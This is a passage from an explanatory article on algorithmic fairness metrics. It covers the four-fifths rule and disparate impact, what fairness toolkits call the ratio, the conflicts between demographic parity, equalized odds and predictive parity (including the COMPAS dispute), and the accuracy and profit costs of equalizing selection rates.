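where s_A and s_B are the selection rates and n_A and n_B the numbers of applicants. The 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96 × SE) to the ratio multiplied by it. For the employer with 20 applicants, it runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.5, so the data are compatible with a severe disadvantage for women and with a large advantage. For the employer with 20,000 applicants it runs from 0.93 to 0.99. That employer's data point to a real gap, but one much smaller than the four-fifths rule is meant to catch.

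Developers who calculate the ratio before anyone uses the tool have to guess who will apply. Raghavan and Kim note that a model with equal selection rates in New York may have unequal ones in Atlanta. A developer can also raise a group's measured selection rate by adding well-qualified members of that group to the test data, without changing the model or its effect on real applicants.

### The metric and the legal doctrine

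Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that researchers should stop calling the ratio "disparate impact". Watkins and Chen (2024) published a revised version under the same title. They distinguish the metric from disparate impact law, and from a finding by a court or regulator that someone has broken that law. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a finding.

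In their account, the four-fifths rule lost its context in five steps:

1. The Guidelines said that certain federal agencies would generally treat a low ratio in employment decisions as evidence. Researchers turned the evidence into a definition.
2. They replaced the selection rate in employment with the rate of any favourable outcome, so that the rule seemed to cover loans and bail as well.
3. They replaced race, sex and ethnic group with any attribute that has two values. This merges groups that the rule compares separately.
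4. They replaced the group with the highest rate by the majority group.
5. They applied the result to a particular data set, and whoever happened to be in the data became the comparison population.

The change of reference group is the easiest to undo. Watkins and colleagues propose dividing each group's selection rate by the highest rate and reporting the lowest result:

R = min over g of P(D = 1 | G = g) / max over h of P(D = 1 | G = h)

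With two groups, requiring R to be at least 0.8 means requiring the ordinary ratio to lie between 0.8 and 1.25, whichever group is in the numerator. (Both versions of the paper misprint the upper limit as 1/(1 − 0.8), which is 5, instead of 1/0.8.) This two-sided test would have flagged the COMPAS ratio of 1.81.

Watkins and colleagues do not claim that a better formula would make the ratio a legal test. A court would still need a suitable comparison population, an appropriate statistical test and a causal link to a particular practice. Regulators also have not adopted the 80% figure in every field. For example, the federal fair-lending rules known as Regulations B and C do not mention it.

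Watkins and Chen also worry that a company that takes a passing ratio as proof of compliance may adjust its data or model until the ratio is high enough, without finding out why the selection rates differed. The proper remedy depends on the cause, which cannot be determined from the ratio.

The critique is right about the law, as *Jones v. City of Boston* shows, but Feldman and colleagues were more careful than the five steps suggest. They wrote that disparate impact is not illegal in itself, that an employer can excuse it by business necessity, and that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula". Other people later reused the definition without these warnings. Watkins and Chen concede that it is hard to establish how far the original paper caused the spread of the 80% threshold in software.

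### What fairness toolkits call the ratio

Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. Audit-AI, from the hiring-software company pymetrics, described 0.8 as a "legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas, another open-source toolkit, applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, including false positive rates, which the four-fifths rule has never covered.

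The survey covered seven toolkits, and the four that were open source had about 675,000 downloads in total. Fairlearn, the only one of the seven that suggested no threshold, accounted for more than half of them. But Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and used AIF360's 80% instead.

Toolkits still differ in the name and threshold they use. Fairlearn now has a section on the four-fifths rule headed "Often Misapplied", which cites Watkins and colleagues. AWS's *Disparate Impact (DI)* describes the version used in Amazon's SageMaker machine-learning service. Under DSSG's *Understanding Output*, the guide to Aequitas, any value between 0.8 and 1.25 still counts as fair. Fiddler, which sells model-monitoring software, also uses the 80% threshold.

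| Toolkit | Name of the measure | What it divides | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Demographic parity ratio | Lowest rate by highest rate | None, with a warning against 0.8 |
| AIF360 | Disparate impact ratio | Unprivileged group's rate by privileged group's | None in the function's reference entry |
| AWS SageMaker | Disparate impact | One chosen group's rate by another's | None in the metric's entry |
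| DSSG's Aequitas | Disparity | Each group's figure by a reference group's | 0.8 to 1.25 |
| Fiddler | Disparate impact | Lower rate by higher rate | Above 0.8 |

The legal name, "disparate impact", remains common elsewhere. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness* uses it for a ratio between any two groups. IBM's *Disparate impact evaluation metric* (2025) extends it to generative AI prompts that ask a model to classify text.

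Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII without a ratio or threshold. The 80% figure came from the Guidelines, where it was not presented as a legal definition. Fiddler is therefore wrong to tell its users that disparate impact is "the only legal metric available" and that other metrics are "not yet codified in US law".

Rounding can change the result near a threshold. In an AWS example, a model grants loans to 60% of one group and 50% of another, and AWS gives the ratio as 0.8. To two decimal places, the ratio is 0.83, which passes under the definition of Feldman and colleagues, whereas exactly 0.8 fails.

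### The case for a simple screening statistic

The people who chose the 80% figure in California wanted a quick way to decide which employers to look at more closely. According to an account of the meeting quoted by Watkins and Chen, the drafters wanted a statistical test, but the state's enforcement staff could not have run one. The figure was a compromise between those who favoured 70% and those who favoured 90%. Federal regulators had a similar need, because in 1978 the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and had to pick out the serious ones.

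Limited computing power is no longer a reason to avoid significance tests, but Raghavan and Kim still defend comparing selection rates as a first step in litigation, because missing or biased records of who was qualified cannot distort those rates.

Raghavan and Kim also value the pressure that such a comparison puts on employers. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but have very different gaps in selection rates. An employer that expects someone to compare the rates has a reason to look for the model with the smallest gap.

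This defence is weaker for developers who test a model before release, because they normally have outcome data for the people in their data set. Raghavan and Kim therefore want them to check the model's accuracy for each group as well. A model that picks people at random has equal selection rates, apart from chance differences, but is useless for hiring.

When the ratio is used as a screen, a missed problem does more harm than a false alarm. An investigator loses only a little time by following up on the employer that selected 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. But an investigator who checks only the bank's ratio of 0.96 won't learn that the bank rejects one group five times as often as the other. The investigator could find this by also comparing rejection rates, which requires no extra data.

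## Why equal selection rates conflict with equalized odds and equal opportunity

The screening tool in the earlier example satisfies equalized odds but has a disparate impact ratio of only 0.76. The ratio is low entirely because the base rates differ: 50% in group A and 30% in group B. When base rates differ, no tool that is better than chance can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds.

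### The selection rate formula

The people a tool selects from a group are some of its qualified applicants and some of its unqualified ones. If p is the group's base rate, t its true positive rate and f its false positive rate, its selection rate is

s = pt + (1 − p)f = f + p(t − f)

In the version on the right, everyone has a chance f of selection, and qualified applicants have an additional chance of t − f. The selection rate is therefore 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50 for group A and 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.38 for group B.

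Under equalized odds, t and f are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's then leaves

s_A − s_B = (t − f)(p_A − p_B)

Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) derive this equation in *Fairness Metrics*. In the example, the gap is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percentage points. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if t equals f, which means the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery would.

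The proof does not depend on how the tool works, so it applies equally to a neural network, a written exam and a human recruiter. Bargh and colleagues point out that the conflict arises even if a model does not use the sensitive attribute.

The conflict also gets worse as the tool gets better. Here is what happens in the example if the employer uses tools of increasing accuracy, all of which satisfy equalized odds:

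| True positive rate | False positive rate | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 46% | 0.92 |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 34% | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |

A perfect predictor selects exactly the qualified applicants, so its selection rates equal the base rates and its ratio is 0.60, the lowest in the table. In each row, qualified applicants from group B are selected more often than in the row above. The group's overall selection rate still falls because fewer of its unqualified applicants are selected, and it has more of them than group A does.

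If the outcome is correlated with group membership, demographic parity rules out even a predictor that is always right. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw and say that such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory". Their objection depends on the recorded outcomes being fair.

Under equalized odds, the gap in selection rates is never larger than the gap in base rates, because t − f cannot exceed 1, the value it takes for a perfect predictor. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) prove this limit in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*. An auditor who knows both base rates can use it without knowing which individuals were qualified. If the tool had selected 50% of group A and 28% of group B, the 22-point gap would exceed the 20-point gap in base rates, and the auditor could conclude that the tool's error rates differed between the groups.

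### When equalized odds is compatible with the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is looser than demographic parity, so some useful tools can satisfy both it and equalized odds. Let p_high and p_low be the higher and lower base rates. The ratio of selection rates is at least 0.8 if

f + p_low(t − f) ≥ 0.8[f + p_high(t − f)]

Collecting the terms in f gives

f(1 − 0.8) ≥ (t − f)(0.8 p_high − p_low)

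With base rates of 50% and 30%, this becomes 0.2f ≥ 0.1(t − f), or t ≤ 3f, so a tool passes only if it selects qualified applicants at no more than three times the rate at which it selects unqualified ones. The tool in the example fails because it selects qualified applicants at four times the rate. To pass while still selecting 80% of qualified applicants, it would have to select about 27% of unqualified applicants instead of 20%, or about 33 more unqualified people from group A and 47 more from group B.

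If the lower base rate is at least four-fifths of the higher one, as with 40% and 50%, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero or negative. Any tool that satisfies equalized odds and does no worse than chance then also passes the four-fifths rule.

The result depends on the base rates themselves as well as their ratio. Suppose only 5% of group A and 3% of group B are qualified. The ratio is still 0.6, but the condition is now t ≤ 21f. When few people are qualified, most of those a typical tool selects are false positives. Equalized odds requires the tool to select unqualified applicants at the same rate in each group, which keeps the groups' overall selection rates close.

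Under the disparate impact doctrine, a plaintiff could use the ratio of 0.76 as evidence of a disparity. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap is more than five standard deviations. The employer could respond with evidence that the tool is job-related, such as that it selects qualified applicants at four times the rate of unqualified ones. The difference between t and f therefore contributes to the gap and also supports the employer's defence.

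### Equal opportunity alongside equal selection rates

Equal opportunity requires only that t be the same in both groups. The false positive rates can differ, and that leaves enough freedom to equalize the selection rates too. Solving the selection rate formula for f gives

f = (s − pt)/(1 − p)

Suppose the employer wants to select 50% of each group and 80% of the qualified applicants in each. For group A, f stays at 20%. For group B, it has to rise to (0.50 − 0.24)/0.7, or 37%. The employer selects 240 qualified applicants from group B, so to reach 500 it also has to select 260 of the 700 unqualified applicants, compared with 140 under the original tool.

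In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) looked for every combination of seven common criteria that a yes-or-no classifier can satisfy when base rates differ. They counted a combination as possible only if it left the classifier real freedom over a range of base rates, which excludes lotteries and perfect predictors. Every pair was possible, so demographic parity is compatible with equal true positive rates (equal opportunity) or with equal false positive rates, which they listed as separate criteria. It is not compatible with both at once, which equalized odds requires.

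The combination is possible only if the common selection rate is at least p_high × t, because f cannot be negative. An employer with places for only 10% of applicants therefore cannot select more than 20% of the qualified applicants in either group. Better information does not remove the problem. An employer that knew exactly who was qualified and selected all of them would take 500 people from group A. To take 500 from group B, it would have to add 200 people it knew were unqualified, or 29% of that group's unqualified applicants.

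The effect of unequal false positive rates depends on what happens to applicants who are wrongly selected. An unqualified applicant has a 20% chance of being selected in group A and a 37% chance in group B. If selection leads to an interview, unqualified applicants from group A are less likely to get one, but it would probably not have led to a job. If selection leads to a loan, unqualified applicants from group B are more likely to take on debts they cannot repay.

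### Lowering the threshold for one group

An employer that wants equal selection rates is more likely to lower group B's threshold until 500 people get through. The effect on error rates depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of qualified and unqualified applicants follow bell curves with the same spread, and the curves are the same in both groups. The results would be roughly as follows:

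| | Qualified people selected | Unqualified people selected | Share of selected people who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 of 500 (80%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 80% |
| Group B, same threshold | 240 of 300 (80%) | 140 of 700 (20%) | 63% |
| Group B, lower threshold | 268 of 300 (89%) | 232 of 700 (33%) | 54% |
| Group B, equal selection rate and equal opportunity | 240 of 300 (80%) | 260 of 700 (37%) | 48% |

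With the lower threshold, the tool selects 120 more people from group B, of whom 28 are qualified. Demographic parity now holds, but group B has higher true positive and false positive rates than group A, so the tool fails both equal opportunity and equalized odds. A qualified applicant from group A has an 80% chance of selection, compared with 89% for a qualified applicant from group B.

If the number of places is fixed at the original 880, the employer has to raise group A's threshold as well as lower group B's to select 440 people from each. On the same assumptions, it would select about 73% of the qualified applicants in group A and 85% of those in group B. The false positive rates would be about 15% in group A and 26% in group B.

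The last two rows of the table show a difficulty with combining demographic parity and equal opportunity. In both rows, the employer selects 500 people from group B. To get from the lower threshold to equal opportunity, the employer would have to replace 28 qualified people from group B with 28 unqualified people from the same group. This would make the true positive rates equal by treating some qualified applicants worse, without helping anyone in group A.

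Lowering group A's threshold as well does not solve the problem. If the tool separates qualified from unqualified people equally well in both groups, thresholds that give equal true positive rates also give equal false positive rates. Equalized odds then holds, but the selection rates must differ because the base rates differ. Equal true positive rates and equal selection rates can hold together only if the tool works less well in group B, which has the lower base rate. Defrance and De Bie are right that this combination is mathematically possible, but an employer whose tool works equally well for both groups would have to make it worse for group B to achieve it.

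### The conflict as a diagram

Bargh and colleagues explain the conflict by plotting the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Each group is a point, and equalized odds means that the two points coincide. A lottery falls somewhere on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and a perfect predictor is in the top left corner.

For a given selection rate s, each group's possible points lie on the straight line pt + (1 − p)f = s. The line slopes downward because a group that gains true positives has to lose false positives to keep its selection rate the same. Its slope is 1 − 1/p, which is −1 for group A and about −2.3 for group B, so the line is steeper for the group with the lower base rate.

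If both groups have the same selection rate s, both lines pass through the point (s, s), because a lottery that selects a share s of everyone selects the same share of the qualified and of the unqualified. The lines have different slopes, so they cross only there. The groups can therefore have both equal selection rates and equal error rates only at that point, which is on the lottery diagonal.

The same graph explains the corrections in the hiring example. As the employer moves the threshold, the results of a useful tool trace a curve above the diagonal. The line for a selection rate of 50% crosses that curve at (20%, 80%) for group A and at (33%, 89%) for group B. Equal opportunity requires the two groups' points to be at the same height, and at a height of 80%, group B's line is at a false positive rate of 37%.

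Bargh and colleagues illustrate the choices with an invented bank that uses an algorithm to decide which mortgage applications to examine further. One-third of the 6,000 experienced workers who apply would repay on time, compared with 10% of the 2,000 young workers. In this table, the figure for experienced workers comes first in each cell:

| Rule | True positive rates | False positive rates | Selection rates |
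|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all three measures | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Equalized odds | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| Demographic parity and equal opportunity | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |
| Demographic parity and equal false positive rates | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 35%, 35% |

A lottery is the rule that is equal on all three measures. In the bottom row, the bank selects the same share of each group and wrongly selects the same share of each group's members who would not repay. But among people who would have repaid, it rejects more than half of the experienced workers and a fifth of the young workers.

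### Predictive parity and sufficiency

Demographic parity also conflicts with sufficiency, which extends predictive parity to the people a tool rejects. Let v be the share of selected people who are qualified and w the share of rejected people who are. Every qualified person is in one of those two sets, so

p = sv + (1 − s)w

If s, v and w are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. This conflict is stricter than the one with equalized odds, because even a lottery has it. 50% of the people a lottery selected from group A would be qualified, compared with 30% of those from group B. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves the general version for scores, which is that no score satisfies both sufficiency and independence (the extension of demographic parity to scores) when base rates differ.

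Predictive parity by itself can hold together with demographic parity. Garg and colleagues show that the true positive rates must then be inversely proportional to the base rates. In the hiring example, the employer could select 240 qualified and 60 unqualified people from each group. The selection rate would be 30% in both groups, and 80% of the people selected from each would be qualified. But the employer would select 80% of the qualified applicants in group B and only 48% of those in group A, rejecting 260 qualified people from group A.

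The conflict with sufficiency concerns the final yes-or-no decision, so a calibrated score can still produce equal selection rates. Garg and colleagues give an example with 100 loan applicants in each of two groups, of whom 56 in the first and 51 in the second would repay. Each applicant gets one of three scores, which are calibrated: among people with the same score, the same share would repay in both groups. The first group has 20 people with the middle score and 40 with the top score, and the second has 40 and 20. If the lender accepts both of these scores, it accepts 60 people from each group and satisfies demographic parity. If it accepts only the top score, it accepts 40 from the first group and 20 from the second.

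### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known conflict between fairness criteria is between equalized odds and predictive parity, and does not involve demographic parity. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the COMPAS risk scores of criminal defendants and found that, among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants had been labelled low-risk about half as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, meaning that about the same share of defendants labelled high-risk reoffended in each group.

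Both sides were right about the figures. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, and proved that a tool with predictive parity could not have had equal error rates as well. In the notation used here, where v is the share of people with a positive label who truly have the predicted outcome, the equation is

f = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − v)/v] × t

If a tool's positive predictive value is the same in both groups but the base rate is not, then its true positive rate and false positive rate cannot both be the same, unless the tool makes no false positive errors or identifies no true positives. Base rates did differ in the Broward County data, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

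Applied to the hiring example, the equation makes it possible to compare the three criteria directly. Suppose the tool selects 80% of qualified applicants in both groups and 20% of unqualified applicants in group A. The false positive rate in group B then has to be

- 9% for predictive parity,
- 20% for equalized odds,
- 37% for demographic parity.

Predictive parity would therefore require the employer to be stricter with unqualified applicants from group B than the original tool was, while demographic parity would require it to be more lenient.

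Chouldechova set demographic parity aside as "a difficult criterion to motivate" in predicting reoffending, because it would require courts to label equal shares of each group as high-risk. Chouldechova uses "disparate impact", a term in the paper's title, to mean the difference between groups in the average penalty defendants receive, for example among those who did not go on to reoffend. This meaning differs from both the ratio and the legal doctrine.

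*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar theorem for scores before anyone applies a threshold. It combines calibration with two conditions that extend equalized odds to scores. Both groups must have the same average score among people who have the predicted outcome, and the same average score among people who do not. All three conditions can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

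The selection rate formula leads to a short proof. Let m₁ be the average score of qualified people and m₀ the average score of unqualified people. A group's average score is m₀ + p(m₁ − m₀). Kleinberg and colleagues use a strict form of calibration, in which 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified, and so on for every score. A group's average score must then equal its base rate. If m₁ and m₀ are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's average from the other's gives

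p_A − p_B = (m₁ − m₀)(p_A − p_B)

When base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so every qualified person must have a score of 1 and every unqualified person a score of 0.

Two of the conditions set by Kleinberg and colleagues require people with the same outcome to have the same average score in each group, m₁ for those with the predicted outcome and m₀ for those without it. If a score meets both conditions and base rates differ, demographic parity in the form of equal average scores requires m₁ − m₀ to be 0, which makes the score useless. Calibration, their other condition, requires the difference to be 1, which makes the score perfect. Real scores fall in between, so those that meet the first two conditions have neither equal averages nor strict calibration when base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against confusing their conditions with statistical parity,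 which they consider often neither feasible nor desirable in assessing risk.

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that the results about demographic parity have attracted less public attention. According to Matsui Smola and Smola, researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already shown that several definitions of fairness could not all hold at once.

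Unequal base rates do not fully explain the difference in COMPAS labels. With equal error rates, the gap in high-risk labels could not have exceeded the 12-point gap in reoffending. In Yuan and Wang's audit, the gap in labels was 26 points, more than twice that limit. Their comparison group differs slightly from Chouldechova's, but much of so large a gap must still come from the unequal error rates that ProPublica reported. Chouldechova's theorem shows that a tool with predictive parity had to have some inequality in error rates, but not that the inequality had to be so large.

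### Approximate equality

All these proofs assume exact equality. If the base rates are close, allowing small departures from the criteria can make a conflict unimportant. For instance, if the base rates in the hiring example were 50% and 45%, the original tool would select 50% of one group and 47% of the other.

With larger differences, a tolerance for small gaps helps less. If the error rates are allowed to differ, the gap in selection rates is

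s_A − s_B = p_A(t_A − t_B) + (1 − p_A)(f_A − f_B) + (p_A − p_B)(t_B − f_B)

The first two terms are a weighted average of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. Matsui Smola and Smola use an equation of this kind to prove a limit on how informative a tool can be in either group:

|t − f| ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates

Suppose the employer in the original example accepts a gap of up to 5 percentage points in each of these rates. The base rates are 20 points apart, so t − f can be at most (5 + 5)/20, or 0.5. The original tool's t − f is 0.6, so it could not meet this standard. If the base rates were only 5 points apart, the limit would be 2, which would rule out no tool because t − f cannot exceed 1.

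Matsui Smola and Smola also show that a decision-maker can trade accuracy for smaller gaps in selection rates by ignoring the tool for some people. If the employer used the original tool for a random half of the applicants and a coin toss for the rest, it would select 65% of qualified applicants and 35% of unqualified ones. Equalized odds would still hold, and the gap in selection rates would fall from 12 points to 6, but the difference between t and f would also fall, from 0.6 to 0.3.

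Researchers disagree about how much it helps to meet the criteria in the COMPAS conflict only approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that even approximate versions of their conditions require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. Bell and Bynum (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, find that with a small margin of error, many models satisfy predictive parity and both halves of equalized odds, even when base rates differ moderately. These results are compatible because the theorem concerns margins shrinking towards zero, while Bell and Bynum consider margins a practitioner might accept. Their result does not cover demographic parity, for which the relevant test is the limit on t − f.

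### More than two outcomes

The proof for demographic parity and equalized odds also assumes that the true outcome has only two values, such as qualified and unqualified. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) prove that with three or more outcomes, a useful classifier can sometimes satisfy both criteria even though the groups differ.

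For example, suppose that half of the applicants in each group are unsuitable for any job at a company. In group A, 30% are suited to sales and 20% to customer support, and in group B the figures are reversed. A tool that recognises suitable people but cannot tell which of the two jobs suits them would give both groups the same results. It would also treat people with the same true outcome alike, regardless of group.

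This works because the tool cannot detect the one way in which the groups differ. Grazioso and colleagues state the condition using a matrix that contains the probability of each prediction for each true outcome. Multiplying the differences between the groups by that matrix must give zero. They consider this exceedingly rare in practice, since the differences come from the population and the matrix depends on how developers trained the model. The exception would also disappear if the company improved the tool enough to distinguish sales applicants from support applicants.

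### Checking base rates first

Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether base rates differ between groups before using demographic parity to judge an algorithm. Without that information, an auditor can overlook large differences in error rates when selection rates are equal, as with the lowered threshold in the hiring example, or can misjudge a tool that has unequal selection rates but makes errors at the same rate in every group.

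Bargh and colleagues are partly concerned with practice in the Netherlands, where researchers have used statistical parity to study who was selected for checks on student grants and who is overrepresented in the criminal justice system. The framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights also relies on statistical parity and does not explicitly mention false positive or false negative rates. Bargh and colleagues want such frameworks to cover both rates. They also say auditors should examine the people an agency applies a model to, because base rates among them may differ from those in the data used to build and test the model.

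Researchers cannot check base rates without a record of true outcomes. Bargh and colleagues suggest that they look for the missing outcomes or at least estimate whether base rates are likely to differ between groups. An agency that checks student grants could do this by investigating a random sample of students, including some whom its algorithm had not flagged.

Even a rough estimate could be useful. Suppose the sample suggested that 12% of one group and 10% of another had received grants they were not entitled to. If the algorithm had equal error rates, the shares it flagged in the two groups could differ by at most two percentage points. If it had flagged 20% of one group and 12% of the other, the agency would know that the algorithm's error rates differed, and could investigate why. But if the estimates were 30% and 10%, the same eight-point gap would be consistent with equal error rates,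 and the agency would have to decide whether equal selection rates or equal error rates mattered more for students facing an investigation.

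## What equal selection rates cost in accuracy and profit

Equalizing selection rates usually reduces a decision-maker's accuracy or profit. Estimates of the loss range from nothing to 30% of a lender's profit, partly because researchers have used different data and defined errors differently.

### The minimum number of errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a tool satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A group's error rate here is the share of its members who are either unqualified but selected or qualified but rejected.

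The proof starts with a single group. The number of people selected minus the number qualified equals the false positives minus the false negatives, because qualified people who are selected appear in both counts and cancel out. That difference cannot be larger than the false positives plus the false negatives, which is the total number of errors. Dividing by the size of the group shows that the distance between its selection rate s and its base rate p is at most its error rate e:

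|s − p| ≤ e

Under demographic parity, s is the same in both groups. The distance between the two base rates cannot be larger than the distance from one base rate to s plus the distance from s to the other, so

|p_A − p_B| ≤ |p_A − s| + |s − p_B| ≤ e_A + e_B

In the hiring example the base rates are 50% and 30%, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20%. With 1,000 applicants in each group, that means at least 200 errors in total and an error rate of 10% or more in at least one group.

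An employer that knew exactly who was qualified could reach this minimum. If it selected 40% of each group, it would reject 100 qualified people from group A and select 100 unqualified people from group B. The original screening tool makes 200 errors in each group, or 400 in total. Lowering group B's threshold until the tool selects 500 people from each group raises group B's errors to 264 and the total to 464. Equal selection rates therefore add 64 errors for the employer using this tool, but they would add 200 for the employer with perfect information, which would otherwise make none.

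If the employer allows a gap in selection rates, the minimum sum of the error rates falls by the size of that gap. A gap of 10 percentage points lowers it to 0.10.

### Why the most accurate rule uses two thresholds

Suppose an employer decides to select 37% of each group. To get as many qualified people as possible, it should rank the members of each group by their probability of being qualified and take the top 37%. Under any other rule, it would reject someone while selecting a member of the same group who is less likely to be qualified. Swapping those two people would raise the expected number of qualified people selected without changing the selection rate. The probability at the 37% cutoff usually differs between groups, so the best rule usually has a different threshold for each group.

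*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves this for exact parity. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) reaches the same result for approximate parity.

The original tool applies one cutoff score to everyone, but the same score means different things in the two groups. If the scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, an applicant at the cutoff has a 50% chance of being qualified in group A and a 30% chance in group B, where fewer people are qualified overall. An employer that only wanted to minimize errors would require a 50% chance in both groups. The results would be roughly as follows:

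| Rule | Group A selected | Group B selected | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | 50% | 25% | 200 | 173 | 373 |
| Original tool (equalized odds) | 50% | 38% | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Equal rates, lower threshold for B only | 50% | 50% | 200 | 264 | 464 |
| Equal rates, fewest errors | 37% | 37% | 225 | 196 | 421 |

To follow the last rule, the employer would select group A applicants with at least a 69% chance of being qualified and group B applicants with at least a 31% chance. Both thresholds are 19 points from 50% because the groups are the same size. If group A had nine times as many applicants as group B, group B's threshold would move nine times as far from 50% as group A's, since a change in the smaller group's threshold affects fewer people.

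Menon and Williamson also worked out the best rule for a decision-maker that does not know who belongs to which group. Each person then gets a separate threshold:

threshold = c + λ(q − r)

Here c is the threshold without a fairness requirement, q is the probability, given a person's other characteristics, that they belong to the group with the higher selection rate (group A), and r is that group's share of all applicants. The number λ is larger when the decision-maker wants a smaller gap in selection rates. With two groups of equal size, c = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, a person who is 80% likely to belong to group A faces a threshold of 0.62, and a person who is 20% likely to belong to it faces a threshold of 0.38.

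The accuracy lost by equalizing selection rates also depends on which applicants get a different decision. If an employer selects someone with a 48% chance of being qualified instead of rejecting them, the probability of an error rises only from 48% to 52%. For someone with a 5% chance, it rises from 5% to 95%. Parity therefore reduces accuracy less when many applicants are close to the threshold. Menon and Williamson prove that each equal-sized step toward equal selection rates lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before, because the best rule starts with the changes that add the least error.

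### Violent crime in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much worse pretrial detention decisions become when detention rates must be equal across racial groups. They used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, the source of the COMPAS data discussed earlier. Their own model predicted whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years, without using race. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants.

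The rule that prevented the most violent crime had a single threshold. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. The favourable decision is release, so the selection rates were 60% and 82%, a ratio of 0.73. Adding a fairness requirement had these effects:

| Requirement | Share of detainees who were low-risk | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
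| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low-risk" detainees are those whom the single threshold would have released. Because the number of detainees was fixed, each took the place of someone with a higher predicted risk. Under equal detention rates, about 5% of all defendants were low-risk detainees. The 9% increase in violent crime is relative to what released defendants would commit under the single threshold.

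These estimates leave out long-term effects and any differences in harm among violent crimes or among detentions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out, for example, that detaining the only carer of young children probably does more harm than detaining someone without children.

They also show that parity can have a cost even if base rates are equal. Suppose two groups have the same average risk, but one has more people at very high and very low risk. A single high threshold would result in a higher detention rate for that group. Zhao and Gordon's minimum error would be zero, but equalizing the detention rates would still require two thresholds and prevent less crime than a single threshold.

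### Profit in a study of credit scores

Hardt and colleagues compared five lending rules using 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The groups were Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people.

| Rule | How the lender sets the thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
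|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% of people do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everyone, at which 82% of people overall do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | A score for each group, so that the same share of non-defaulters qualifies | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two scores for each group, with a random decision for people between them, so that non-defaulters qualify at one common rate and defaulters at another | 80.2% |
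| Demographic parity | A score for each group, so that the same share of each group qualifies | 69.8% |

Under demographic parity, the lender loses 30.2% of the maximum profit, more than four times as much as under equal opportunity. Equalized odds is also expensive, because the scores predict default less well for some groups and the lender must then be equally inaccurate for every group. A better credit score would reduce the cost of equal opportunity and equalized odds, but it would not remove the cost of demographic parity, because even a perfect predictor would violate demographic parity here.

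The race-blind rule costs the lender almost nothing, but among people who would not default, it makes Black people much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reverses that disadvantage.

The profit figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of a default. The lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, so each default costs about 4.6 times as much as a good loan earns (82 divided by 18). The calculation assumes that all loans are the same size and that the lender cannot charge riskier borrowers more.

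The definition of default is also unusually broad. At the common cutoff score of 620, about 18% of people would default on at least one account, but only about 2% would default on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader definition because it made the differences between the criteria clearer. The ranking of the rules is therefore more informative than the exact percentages, and the 69.8% figure is not a forecast for a real bank.

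### Small losses and slack in the model

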